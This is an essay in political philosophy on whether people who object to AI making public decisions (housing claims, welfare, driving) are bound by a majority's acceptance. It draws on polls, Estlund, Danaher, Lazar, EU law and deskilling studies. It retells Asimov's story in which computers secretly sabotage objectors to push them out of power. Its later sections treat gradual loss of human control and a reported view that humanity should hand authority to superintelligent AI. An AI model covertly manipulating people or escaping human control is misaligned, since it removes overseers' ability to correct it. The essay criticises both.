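Most of these surveys ask about arrangements that respondents have never experienced, and don't mention the drawbacks of the alternative. In the welfare scenario by Wuttke and colleagues, officials took four to six weeks over a standard claim, while the AI often approved simple ones within a day. A parent who tells a pollster that no machine should decide her claim might choose the machine if her family had nowhere to sleep that night. Someone who approves of AI decisions in general may also feel differently after one goes against him.

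People's stated views on AI also don't reliably predict what they do. In the experiments on moral advice, participants rated a human adviser as more reliable than an AI but followed both about equally. People who tell pollsters that AI should never have the final say may still let it decide in practice by accepting its answers without checking them.

People who use AI often are also far more willing to accept its decisions than people who don't use it. In YouGov's June survey, 52% of people who used AI at least daily would let it negotiate a major purchase without oversight, compared with 8% of people who never used it. Using AI may make people more willing to let it decide, in which case objectors will become rarer as use spreads, or people who are already willing may use it more. The Rutgers surveys support the second explanation, because confidence in AI stayed at 46% while the share of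 people who had used it rose by 22 percentage points.

The same people do not always object to AI decisions. Between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence in AI fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Some people who object now may later become supporters, depending on who is in power. A person can also object to one use of AI and welcome another, so each decision may have a different minority of objectors.

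### Why people object

Many people distrust the companies behind AI. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% thought AI companies were encouraging its use to give themselves more power. According to Gallup (2026), 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, and in Quinnipiac's poll 5% thought the people or organisations leading AI development represented their interests. Changing who controls the AI might answer this objection, but making it more accurate wouldn't. Greater accuracy might even strengthen the objection, since a system that everyone relies on gives its owner more power.

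Other objectors want someone to listen to them. Tripathi, a doctor commenting on the health poll in HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust For AI In Health Care*, warned that AI "doesn't understand your story". If he means that the AI lacks information, the patient could tell it more. But she may also want the decision made by a person who has listened to her and whom she can question afterwards. In a release from Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026), Tripathi advised patients to consult their care team for the final plan.

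One objection is that algorithms violate people's dignity by treating them as cases. Chugunova and Luhan cite research in which people saw algorithmic decisions as reductionist, or as ignoring what was unique about them. An officer who has three minutes for each file probably also ignores what is unique about each person, so this objection supports giving officers more time at least as much as it supports removing the AI.

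Religious objectors may reject an AI's judgements however accurate they are. A monk who obeys his abbot to come closer to God wouldn't get the same benefit from obeying a machine, even if its orders were better. In Pew's survey, 73% said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God, though some of them may have no faith and just dislike the idea. Church Times' *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (2025) notes that churches have also been uncertain about AI. Brad Hill, who works for a technology company serving ministry leaders, told Christianity Today that believers had similar reservations about the printing press, television and the internet. None of those inventions offered spiritual advice of its own, so the objection to AI may not fade as his comparison suggests.

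Pride in a skill can also make people reluctant to rely on AI. Dagmar, a German lawyer whom Beacock and colleagues interviewed, used chatbots for translation but feared that colleagues or clients would think her lazy. Travis, an American who used AI to analyse data, made himself do a simple sum in his head because he was afraid of "getting dumb". In YouGov's survey, 49% of workers said AI definitely couldn't do their own job as well as they could, but only 23% said this about most other people's jobs. Workers may be flattering themselves, or they may know about difficulties in their work that outsiders don't see.

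### What objecting costs

Other people's habits can make it hard to act on any of these reasons. Among employed Americans in the 2026 Rutgers survey, 31% said their job required them to use AI. In the previous year's New Jersey survey, 44% of workers with graduate degrees said the same, according to NJ ACTS. An employee in such a job who objects to AI may have to choose between acting on her objection and keeping her salary, even though nobody has forbidden her to object.

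People also struggle to object to something they don't know about. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. It found that 46% weren't sure whether their doctors had used AI in their care. It also found that 53% thought they had little or no say in the matter, and 63% wanted more say.

The cost per person of offering human decisions rises as fewer people ask for them. Suppose the council keeps officers to decide claims for families who refuse the AI, at a cost of £100,000 a year. If 500 families use the service, it costs £200 per family. If all but 20 switch to the AI because it is quicker, it costs £5,000 per family, and the council has a good reason to cut the service. The last 20 will then wait longer for officers who get less practice. This can lead to the situation in the tax scenario about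 contesting decisions, where the AI also conducts the first review of any objection and taxpayers reach a human reviewer only by going to court.

The 480 families who switched chose the AI because they needed a home soon, and they may not have wanted the result. Some of them might tell a pollster that a person should always make the final decision, but together they made it harder for anyone to avoid the AI. Elsa, a German actor and care worker in the study by Beacock and colleagues, used AI every day and still felt powerless over its effect on society. "I can't stop it," she said. Whether the families who switched wronged the other 20 depends on what a majority may ask of people who object.

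## Whether the majority's acceptance binds those who object

In Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict", collected in *I, Robot* (1950), four giant computers called Machines run the world's economy. Wars have ended, and most people are content to do what the Machines recommend. But Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, notices small things going wrong. A steel company overproduces, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind, and a mercury mine in Spain produces less than it should. In each case, at least one of the people in charge belongs to the Society for Humanity, a small group of powerful people who think the Machines are destroying human initiative. Byerley suspects them of deliberately ignoring the Machines' advice, but his adviser Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, tells him he is wrong. According to Shmoop's *I, Robot "The Evitable Conflict" Summary*, the Machines caused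 the trouble themselves to push members of the Society out of powerful positions.

The Machines treat the objectors quite gently. A manager called Vrasayana takes a job with less pay and responsibility, and a regional official remarks that Vrasayana isn't really suffering. Francisco Villafranca, the canal's engineer, fares worse. He insists that he followed the Machine's figures and that it later gave different ones, but his superior assumes he is looking for something to blame. If Calvin is right, Villafranca was probably telling the truth, and he lost his post and his reputation because of his opinions.

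Calvin argues that people never controlled their own future, because the weather, the economy and wars always shaped it. But the weather doesn't single out people who object to it, as the Machines did with members of the Society. Byerley wanted to outlaw the Society and bar its members from important jobs, which he admitted would mean giving up some civil liberties. His plan is harsher than what the Machines did, but in one way it is better, because the members would have known who was acting against them and could have argued their case before Congress. Villafranca has no such decision to appeal. The majority is also worse off, because it loses critics without noticing that they were removed.

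The wrong can't simply be that the Machines overruled them. Villafranca could hardly complain about losing his job if he had ignored good advice and caused a cave-in. The council's AI also overrules families who object to it, and it does so openly. Whether that wrongs them depends on how far the majority's acceptance justifies overruling them.

In one sense the Machines are plainly legitimate. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among people subject to a power, that those who hold it do so rightfully. He warns that good performance doesn't guarantee this belief, since social media gave people far more chances to speak but many of them still asked why a few firms should set the rules. His warning is useful to a council that wants residents to accept its AI, but it doesn't help a family that already objects, because a majority can be mistaken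 about whether a power is rightful. The family wants to know whether the council is legitimate in the other sense, of having the right to impose the decision on them.

### Why knowing best gives nobody the right to rule

The philosopher David Estlund calls rule by the wise "epistocracy". Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, divides the case for it into three claims:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, whatever people think of them.
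2. A few people know better than the rest which decisions those are.
3. Their better knowledge justifies giving them political authority over the rest.

Anyone who accepts all three should want the wise to rule. If we replace "a few people" with "an AI", the argument supports the council's system and might also support the Machines.

Estlund accepts the first claim because, if no law could be more just than another, campaigners for civil rights would have been deeply confused in thinking they were making the law more just. He accepts the second because everyone thinks that some people's political judgement is much worse than other people's. These differences are compatible with moral equality, since equal respect doesn't depend on equal wisdom.

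Estlund rejects the inference from knowing better to having authority, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" A patient is wise to defer to her surgeon, but the surgeon is allowed to operate mainly because the patient consented. Most people never consented to their government, so expertise alone would have to justify its authority, and Estlund thinks it can't. Raz's critics similarly argued that nobody has a duty to obey a financial expert.

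Estlund's reason is that power over people needs a justification they could accept. Otherwise, people with the one true religion, whichever it is, would be entitled to rule everyone else. He requires a justification acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, and he disqualifies views such as the belief that one race should rule another. If every actual person had to agree, a single Nazi could block any just law. A view can be qualified without being true, so even if the pope really knows God's will, atheists are entitled to laws that don't rest on Catholic doctrine.

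The requirement lets Estlund resist rule by experts without showing that they are bad at it. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he answers the suggestion that economists should get more votes because they know best. He argues that it is enough that some reasonable citizens could doubt them, and doesn't claim that there are strong reasons to do so. He had put the difficulty as a question, "Who will know the knowers?", in an earlier essay, *Making truth safe for democracy*.

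When an AI has a long public record, such as hundreds of thousands of scan readings confirmed by biopsy, a person who still doubts that it outperforms doctors may no longer be reasonable. Estlund's protection for objectors would then weaken as the AI improved, at least in fields where people can check the results. It would remain strong on moral questions, such as which family deserves a flat first, because no track record can settle who answers them best. The protection also depends on who decides which doubts are reasonable, since a council that could disqualify its critics by calling them irrational could easily meet the requirement.

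Other philosophers think Estlund's requirement rules out less than he hopes. Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, argues that it doesn't rule out giving some citizens extra votes. He also points out that rule by the wise needn't mean rule by a permanent elite, since a group might know better on only a few subjects for a limited time. An AI system that is good only at housing claims would fit this description.

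*Authority and Expertise* gives a reason to resist experts that doesn't depend on whether every reasonable person could accept them, so no one has to sort doubters into reasonable and unreasonable. An expert's authority is justified only if it makes up for the shortcomings of the people who obey. If they would run into much the same problems by obeying, it isn't justified. Voters who are poor judges of housing policy may be equally poor at choosing an AI to make it, or at noticing that an update has made the AI worse. This argument also weakens if the AI's quality becomes easy to see.

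### Rule by algorithm

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), applies Estlund's argument to computers. By "algocracy" he means a system of government in which algorithms organise the information that decisions depend on, and so limit how people can take part. A government can be an algocracy without any machine seizing power. He does not mean the word as an insult, because he thinks such systems can do a great deal of good.

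He borrows a distinction from the debate about military drones. A person is "in the loop" if the system acts only on her command, "on the loop" if it acts alone but she can stop it, and "out of the loop" if she can't stop it. The housing officer with three minutes for each file is formally on the loop, but in most cases she is effectively out of it.

Danaher argues that legitimate public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them. Growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder, so he concludes that it threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even good ones. He thinks taxpayers, for example, must be able to examine and criticise the factors a system uses to pick out likely tax evaders, though they needn't follow every line of code.

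He illustrates the danger with Amazon's warehouses. Older warehouses kept books with books and furniture with furniture, so anyone could learn where things were. Amazon's system puts each item on any free shelf, and a worker can find it only by following a route the computer plans. Everybody understands that the purpose is to save space and time, but nobody can find anything without the system. Danaher fears that public administration could go the same way through a series of sensible improvements.

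Danaher doubts that resisting such systems is the right response, because they are already widespread and removing them would harm people. For example, understaffed tax offices would miss more evasion, leaving less money for public services. He also cites the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who argues that automation can protect minorities from officials' prejudices, and that this may be why some members of a privileged majority dislike it. Danaher notes that algorithms can copy those prejudices too. Still, an objector who wants the council to scrap its AI owes an explanation to any family that the officers would have treated worse.

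Accommodating the systems, by keeping them and finding some way for people to stay involved, turns out to be difficult as well. Danaher examines four proposals:

- People could review the algorithms' decisions. But some systems are too complex for anyone to review, and others only experts could understand, so the public would have to defer to the experts instead.
- Drugs or implants could make citizens cleverer. But modest improvements wouldn't help anyone follow a system that weighs billions of pieces of data.
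- Citizens could record officials, as officials record them. This would give them more information, but no better understanding of what the algorithm does with it.
- Each citizen could have an algorithm of her own to interpret the government's. But she would then defer to hers. In chess, Danaher notes, the strongest players were not the best partners for a computer, because they overruled it too often.

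He ends by suggesting that review combined with enhancement might work, though he is pessimistic about having both in time.

The last of these proposals looked futuristic in 2016, but a refused family can now show the council's letter to an AI assistant and ask what is wrong with the decision. Danaher's objection applies if the family just believes the assistant, but not if the assistant points out that the council's summary never mentions the stairs, because the family knows about the stairs. People can contest a decision well by checking one important point, without understanding the whole system. Checking one point helps much less when the dispute is about how the AI weighed the stairs against another family's overcrowding.

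Danaher treats opacity as the source of the trouble. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, finds this too simple and argues that opacity removes legitimacy only when it leads rulers to violate their obligations to the public and the public's rights. An official who hides her reasons may be breaking a duty to account for herself. But an algorithm doesn't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so it can't break them by being opaque. Volkov concludes, without claiming that rule by algorithm would be legitimate, that the standards for human rulers don't apply to it with the same force and that its critics need a new argument.

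The objection is strongest against a government with no people in it. The council has duties even if its AI has none. If families have a right to know why they were refused, the council violates that right by using a system that can't give reasons, much as an employer who must keep records can't escape that duty by buying a machine that doesn't keep them. Volkov's point would become more pressing if the councillors withdrew and nobody left had a duty to answer.

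### Explanations owed to the public

The philosopher Seth Lazar gives the fullest account of what people in charge must be able to explain. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), he argues that anyone with power over others must explain what they use it for, how they use it, and who gave them the right to it. A good purpose settles only the first of these. Even a wise and kind dictator is objectionable, because people who live under him are not his equals and don't govern themselves.

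The public must also be able to tell that the answers are satisfactory. Lazar imagines a town that appoints a hundred litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record. The next day a stranger tells you to pick up some litter that you didn't drop, and she has no way to prove that she is a constable. The town meant to give her authority over you, but it seems to have failed. If nobody can verify an authorisation, nobody can withdraw it either. On this view the Machines in Asimov's story wronged Villafranca and everybody else, because nobody had authorised them to remove people from office and nobody could find out that they were doing it.

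Lazar thinks that officials owe explanations mainly to the whole political community, and only partly to the person they decide about. A family that was correctly refused may have little to complain of, even if the procedure was improper. The other residents still have a complaint, because the council exercised power in their name without the right to exercise it that way. The explanations must let a reasonably competent citizen see which rules the system applies, what evidence it uses, whether it treats similar cases alike, and who is responsible for it, but they needn't cover how the model works in detail. In Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, an automated system sent debt notices to people it wrongly identified as having been overpaid benefits. An explanation that emerged in court showed that the system had averaged people's incomes under a rule the government had no right to use.

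Accuracy may matter more than explanation in medicine, where most patients would prefer a treatment that works better to one that doctors can explain. Lazar answers that this preference is sensible because trials can prove that the treatment works, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and both want the same thing. Public decisions often lack all three conditions. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because an algorithm predicts another arrest, nobody will ever learn what he would have done if released. A council that refuses a family also has an interest in saving money that the family doesn't share.

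This reply depends partly on present conditions. A council could one day have an AI with an excellent record, owned by the town and tested by people the families trust. Lazar would still object to relying on reasons nobody understands. He compares a community that does so to a person who bases every decision on a horoscope and happens to do well. She is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and knows why they are right. But an AI might explain itself better than the present system does, since it could give each family a page of reasons, while an officer with three minutes can give them only a sentence. If the AI acted on those reasons and voters could replace it, Lazar's conditions would be nearly met. Objectors could then fairly say they disliked the arrangement, but it would be harder for them to say it had no authority over them.

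### Why a vote can bind the losing side

An elected council gets its right to use an AI from voters, including some who voted against it. It isn't obvious why the losers should accept the result, since being outnumbered doesn't make them wrong.

One answer is that a vote is fair because everyone has the same influence on it. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, replies that flipping a coin is also fair, and much easier, but nobody would accept a government that chose its laws that way. He thinks we want people's views to count partly because we expect those views to reflect some intelligence.

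Condorcet's jury theorem can make majorities seem more reliable than they are. Under the theorem, a majority becomes almost certain to be right on a yes-or-no question as the number of voters grows, provided that each voter judges independently and is more likely to be right than wrong. With 1,001 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time. But if each voter is right only 45% of the time, the majority is almost always wrong, and real voters influence one another, so their judgements aren't independent. Estlund doesn't rely on the theorem. His argument requires only that democracy do better than chance, and better than any other method that all qualified points of view could accept.

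Estlund compares the authority of law to that of a jury's verdict. A jailer may not release a prisoner because he privately thinks the jury made a mistake, and neighbours may not punish someone the jury acquitted. The verdict binds them even when it is wrong, because it came from a procedure that tends to get things right. If juries decided by lot, it would be hard to see why anyone should respect their verdicts. In the same way, a law can bind people who correctly believe that it is unjust, though Estlund accepts that there are limits.

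The jury model also suggests a defence of the council's AI, which is that its decisions should bind at least as firmly as officers' decisions because it gets more cases right. Estlund can answer that better performance isn't enough, because the procedure must also be acceptable to all reasonable people, and an AI that some may reasonably doubt fails this test. But if the council can lawfully appoint officers whom some residents distrust, it can presumably appoint a system that some distrust. Everyone must be able to accept the way the town makes such choices, but not every choice. Residents who lost the vote on the AI can campaign against it at the next election and have it removed if they win.

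### What a majority cannot vote away

A majority may not have the right to vote to end voting, because the losers would have no chance of winning later. Suppose a town votes by 70% to 30% to let an AI make all its laws from now on, with no way to take the power back. The 30% had reason to accept earlier defeats because they kept an equal say in later decisions, and this vote takes that say away. It also binds children who had no vote.

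John Locke gave an older reason in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He argued that nobody can give another person more power than he has himself. Each of the 70% may let the AI run their own affairs, as the woman with the job abroad did. But none of them has absolute power over their neighbours, so they can't give the AI that power, however many of them there are. Locke similarly argued that the people gave parliaments power "only to make laws, and not to make legislators". A council that has an AI apply housing criteria the council wrote is still making the rules, but if it permanently lets the AI write the criteria, it is appointing a legislator.

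This reasoning seems to go too far, since it would also mean that 70 people couldn't bind 30 to anything. But Rousseau wrote that majority rule is itself something people agree on, and "presupposes unanimity, on one occasion at least". The 30 are bound because they, too, belong to an arrangement in which majorities decide. Their agreement covers the laws that majorities make under that arrangement, but not replacing it with a ruler. Rousseau added that a people that simply promises to obey dissolves itself by doing so.

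Hardly anybody ever agreed to majority rule, so it is hard to argue that consent binds those who object. Estlund answers that if it would be wrong to refuse to consent to an authority, the authority binds us as if we had consented. He calls this normative consent. He thinks people setting up the first courts would be wrong to refuse a decent jury system, and that the same is true of democracy. Defenders of a superhuman AI could use the same argument, saying that it would be wrong to refuse a ruler who would save many lives. Their only remaining obstacle would then be Estlund's acceptability requirement.

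They could also point out that democracies already give power away. Elected governments let central banks set interest rates and courts strike down laws, and constitutions bind people born long after anyone voted on them. But voters can change these arrangements, even if it takes years. Some constitutions prevent voters from giving up that ability. Germany's Basic Law of 1949, for example, forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy.

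If the AI were very good, keeping the vote would do some harm, because people would be worse off, and some might die, whenever voters wrongly overruled it. But a town can have nearly all the benefit of a better judge by following the AI year after year while keeping the power to stop. Keeping that power protects the town against an AI that turns out to serve its maker, and it leaves the minority a reason to accept defeat. These advantages seem to outweigh the harm from voters' mistakes, though someone who cares only about results could disagree once the risk of a bad AI was close to zero.

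### Driving

A majority's claim is much stronger when it wants to stop an objector from endangering others. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (*Fortune*, November 2026) reports the company's finding that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A man who insists on driving himself may love driving and distrust computers, but the people he might hit have not agreed to bear the extra risk.

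Driving also avoids most of the difficulties with housing. Everybody agrees that a crash that injures someone is bad, and anyone can count crashes, so any doubts reasonable people have about the AI will shrink as its record grows. The passenger still decides where to go, and parliament still decides the speed limit. Amodei also counted driving among the things AI can do without running the world.

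This doesn't mean a parliament should ban human drivers now. The 82% compares Waymo's cars with human drivers as a group, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so it overstates the danger of a careful driver. The cars also don't run everywhere, and some people, such as farmers on mountain roads, can't use them. In November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure, though they continued to carry passengers on city streets.

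A fair majority would start with smaller restrictions. It could make the driving test harder, charge human drivers more for insurance to cover the extra risk, or keep them off the busiest city streets where driverless cars are plentiful. If many avoidable deaths remained, a ban on human driving on public roads could be justified, much as laws against drunk driving are, and people could still drive on private tracks. An objector might say that driving makes him who he is. That gives the majority a reason to leave him somewhere to drive, but it doesn't give him a right to drive where he endangers others, such as past a school.

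### Refusing for oneself and refusing for everyone

The driving example suggests that an objector may refuse for himself if the decision is mainly about his own life and his refusal puts little burden on others. A patient can refuse an AI's diagnosis, as she can refuse a surgeon's advice. A worshipper can refuse its spiritual guidance, and the woman with the job offer can ignore its advice about leaving. Even if everyone else in the town follows an AI on such matters and does better for it, they have no claim on the objector's choice.

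An objector can't opt out alone when one decision covers everybody, as with a town's budget or housing criteria. If a single resident in a town of 10,000 could block the AI, he would be deciding for the other 9,999. His veto would also keep the old system in place. If that system wrongly refused more families than the new one would, he would be deciding that some of them will go without a home. He has a right to argue, vote and receive an explanation, but the decision belongs to the town.

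I think an objector can veto for everyone only when the majority proposes to give away something it has no right to. That covers ending elections, removing any means of replacing the AI, and punishing people for opposing it, which is roughly what happened to Villafranca. In these cases he needn't show that the AI is bad or that most people agree with him. Courts and constitutions usually have to enforce this limit for him, because no single citizen can be trusted to say when the majority has exceeded it.

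Many cases fall between a private choice and a single decision for all. Families compete for the same flats, so an officer's mistakes can hurt families who never asked for an officer. The council could limit this harm by setting aside a share of flats for the families who choose an officer. If 20 of 500 families did, she would allocate 4% of the flats among them. Families would have to choose before they saw any result, or families the AI refused would switch to the officer.

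### The legal right to a human decision

European law already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Danaher quotes its predecessor, a 1995 directive that required EU members to grant such protection.

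Under Article 22, an organisation may still automate the decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests. In the first two cases, the person can state her view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. In the third, a parliamentary majority can let a council's AI decide claims alone, as long as the law includes suitable safeguards. So Article 22 protects an objector more against organisations than against the majority.

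Much also depends on the word "solely". If an officer signs each refusal after three minutes, the council may say that a person decided. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder to argue in 2023, when it ruled that a company that calculates credit scores can itself be making an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. By that reasoning, an AI's recommendation might count as the decision if officers almost always follow it.

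The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and override or stop it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. In the meantime, councils will buy systems and reorganise their staff, and they may find it expensive to add real oversight afterwards.

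Neither law guarantees that a person will decide the case from the beginning. A family can have someone review the decision, and if the AI is nearly always right, the reviewer will nearly always confirm it. The review may still be worth having, because the reviewer can explain the refusal and correct the file. But it requires officers who are able to judge a claim, and a right to human intervention doesn't ensure that there are any.

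If almost everyone accepts the AI, the human route dwindles, as it did for the council that paid £100,000 a year to serve 20 families. Objectors should accept some inconvenience, so a family that wants an officer can't complain about a modest wait that results from its own choice. It has a better complaint if it waits for years because the council cut every post but one, since that delay results from what the majority decided to spend. The majority can't then cite the empty queue as proof that nobody wanted a human decision.

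The council could avoid much of this by having its officers also judge 80 randomly chosen claims a year to check the AI. The same £100,000 would then cover 100 files instead of 20, and the 20 families would be using a service that existed for everyone's benefit. The other 480 would pay for this through their taxes, and would benefit because any of them might object to the next decision.

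## How separate delegations become a handover that is hard to reverse

A council can lose the ability to judge housing claims without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose it receives 10,000 claims a year, and an officer needs three hours to read a file, talk to the family and reach a decision. That is 30,000 hours a year, enough work for 20 officers. In the first year the council has an AI summarise the files, because officers spend so long searching doctors' letters. The summaries are good, so the next year the AI also recommends decisions. Auditors find that it applies the criteria more accurately than the officers do, and the council, which is short of money, cuts the time for each file to three minutes. At that speed one officer could get through all the claims in 500 hours, a third of her working year, so the council doesn't replace officers who retire.

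By the sixth year the criteria are out of date, and nobody on the staff knows enough about claims to rewrite them. Councillors ask the AI for a draft, make two small changes and approve it. Each step was reasonable. Anyone who opposed the summaries would have had to tell families why they should wait while officers looked for letters. But the town has now more or less stopped governing its own housing, and councillors never voted on whether it should.

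### How officers stop disagreeing

Smith's essay on artificial agency, whose abstract appears on Legal Theory Blog, is about sequences like this one. Every step is sound, but over a career the officers may lose the capacities that human control depends on.

The council speeds up this loss by asking officers to justify their decisions only when they depart from the AI's recommendation. If a justification takes 20 minutes, disagreeing with the AI takes nearly eight times as long as agreeing with it. Disagreeing is also riskier, because officers have to answer for a mistaken override but not for following a mistaken recommendation. They soon disagree only when they are certain. Their manager sees very few overrides, concludes that the AI rarely makes mistakes, and cuts the time for each file again.

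The AI's summaries have a slower effect. An officer who trained on full files may remember to ask about stairs even if the summary leaves them out. Her successor has seen only summaries and learns from them what a housing claim consists of. Eventually somebody shortens the application form by removing questions the AI never uses. After that, an auditor who checked the original files would find nothing about stairs in them either.

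Smith adds that the benefits of preserving human judgement will become harder to measure as AI improves. While the AI is mediocre, the council can count the mistakes its officers catch. Once the AI is nearly always right, officers catch almost none, and paying them seems pointless. Their skill would still be valuable if the supplier went bankrupt or an update made the system worse, but annual budgets don't include that value.

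### Whether skill really fades

The best-known measurement of this kind of loss comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four centres in Poland introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen, and doctors then used it for some examinations but not others. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the change. According to Zhou's review, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change, but in only 22.4% of 648 after it. The 19 doctors had 28 years' experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

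The AI may not have caused the whole drop, or any of it. The researchers compared two periods instead of running a randomised experiment, and the patients in the two periods differed. They adjusted for the differences they knew about, but Zhou points out that they didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which could affect how much the doctors found. The average number of adenomas per examination didn't fall significantly, and the number of advanced ones hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation. Its search found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after using AI.

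A later Norwegian trial had a more reassuring result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. In the table, the Norwegian figures show how often doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres, and the Polish figures show how often they found an adenoma.

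| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors were not significantly better or worse after losing the AI than before they had it. Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the difference from Poland. The Polish doctors were still using the AI with other patients, so their skill may have dipped only while they could expect its help. If so, the loss is real but reversible, which would help anyone who wants to take a decision back from an AI. But no Norwegian doctor used the AI for more than about 300 examinations, and all of them had learned to work without it. Some of the less experienced ones did so few examinations afterwards that the trial could have missed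 a modest change. The trial is therefore weak evidence about a housing officer who has followed an AI for ten years, and no evidence about one who has never judged a claim without it.

Patients may not mind if their doctor's unaided skill declines. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre imagined one side asking "who cares if more cancer is identified", and the other replying that an unsupervised AI could make its own mistakes on a massive scale. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if doctors who use AI get worse at working without it, trials comparing their results with and without AI may exaggerate how much it helps. The council's auditors could make the same mistake by comparing the AI with officers who have had three minutes a file for five years,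 because any decline in the officers' skill would increase the AI's lead even if the AI never improved.

### Competition between firms and between states

Unlike a council managing its housing list, a firm can lose work to faster rivals, which is why Ball expects managers to give up control once human involvement only slows a business down. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds that a firm can copy an AI if it has the computing power but needs years to train a person, and that governments tax and regulate human labour much more heavily than AI. People also react before the AI arrives. A student who expects AI to judge housing claims in ten years' time won't train as a housing officer, so the council may have to automate because it can't find anyone to hire.

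Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to run. A government funded by taxes needs citizens who are able and willing to work, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to shoot. States funded by oil need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. If AI did most of the work and policing, every state might be in that position. States would also be afraid to hold back from using AI, because a rival that let AI run its defences might gain an advantage.

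It may be hard to use one institution to correct another. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state, but the state would no longer depend on their work. Companies could also spend their growing profits on influencing the law. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose their influence for good even if every AI did what its operator asked. People might have no say in where society was going, even if they were rich.

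This argument establishes the direction of the incentives but not their strength. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption looks safer now than it did when Kulveit and colleagues wrote. It's less clear that competition always defeats attempts to restrain it. Factories that employed children had an advantage over those that didn't, until governments banned child labour for all of them at once. States are harder to restrain this way because no government has authority over them.

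### The silent consensus

Ball reports that many people in the AI industry believe people will inevitably lose control of the world's affairs, or find it very hard to imagine how they could keep it. He calls this belief the "silent consensus". Those who hold it seldom say so openly, and some of them dislike the prospect. In his account, people could lose control without an AI rebelling or an owner wanting power over others.

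Alexis de Tocqueville feared something similar. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he imagined a mild government that looks after its citizens, manages their affairs and gradually spares them the trouble of thinking. He expected them to put up with this because they had chosen their guardians themselves. He thought elections wouldn't save them, because people who have given up the habit of governing themselves are unlikely to choose their rulers well. The councillors in the sixth year are in that position, since they may still replace the AI but can no longer tell whether another one would be better.

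Ball gives two reasons why people should stay in charge. The first is that a citizen doesn't lose his standing because his neighbour has better judgement, so the arrival of a wiser machine shouldn't take it away either. This is close to Estlund's reply to experts who want to be in charge, and is as strong, because it holds however good the machine is. The second, weaker reason is that people built civilisation and discovered ethics and law, so the inheritance is theirs. But hardly anyone alive discovered any ethics or law, and we don't give people more votes because their ancestors achieved more.

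One objection to Ball is that people have no control over the world to lose, since wars and markets already produce results that nobody chose. Ball accepts that there is no "we" who decides what happens, but answers that human beings together are still the main actors on Earth, since no other species seriously competes with them for resources. That may not comfort someone who has never had any influence. Kulveit and colleagues give a better answer. Powerful people currently have to work through other people, who can strike, resign, leak documents or be persuaded to change their minds. That dependence has failed to prevent many atrocities, but it has ended some regimes, and even people with no power benefit from living under rulers who need somebody's cooperation.

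### The dispute of November 2026

The unspoken consensus became a public dispute on 25 November 2026, when Axios published *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026). *AI leaders clash* reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Mills's sources said some employees thought people would, and in many cases should, hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. On this view, once an AI demonstrably prevents disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so is irrational or even unethical. The sources were anonymous, so it is hard to know how many employees think this or how much authority they have in mind.

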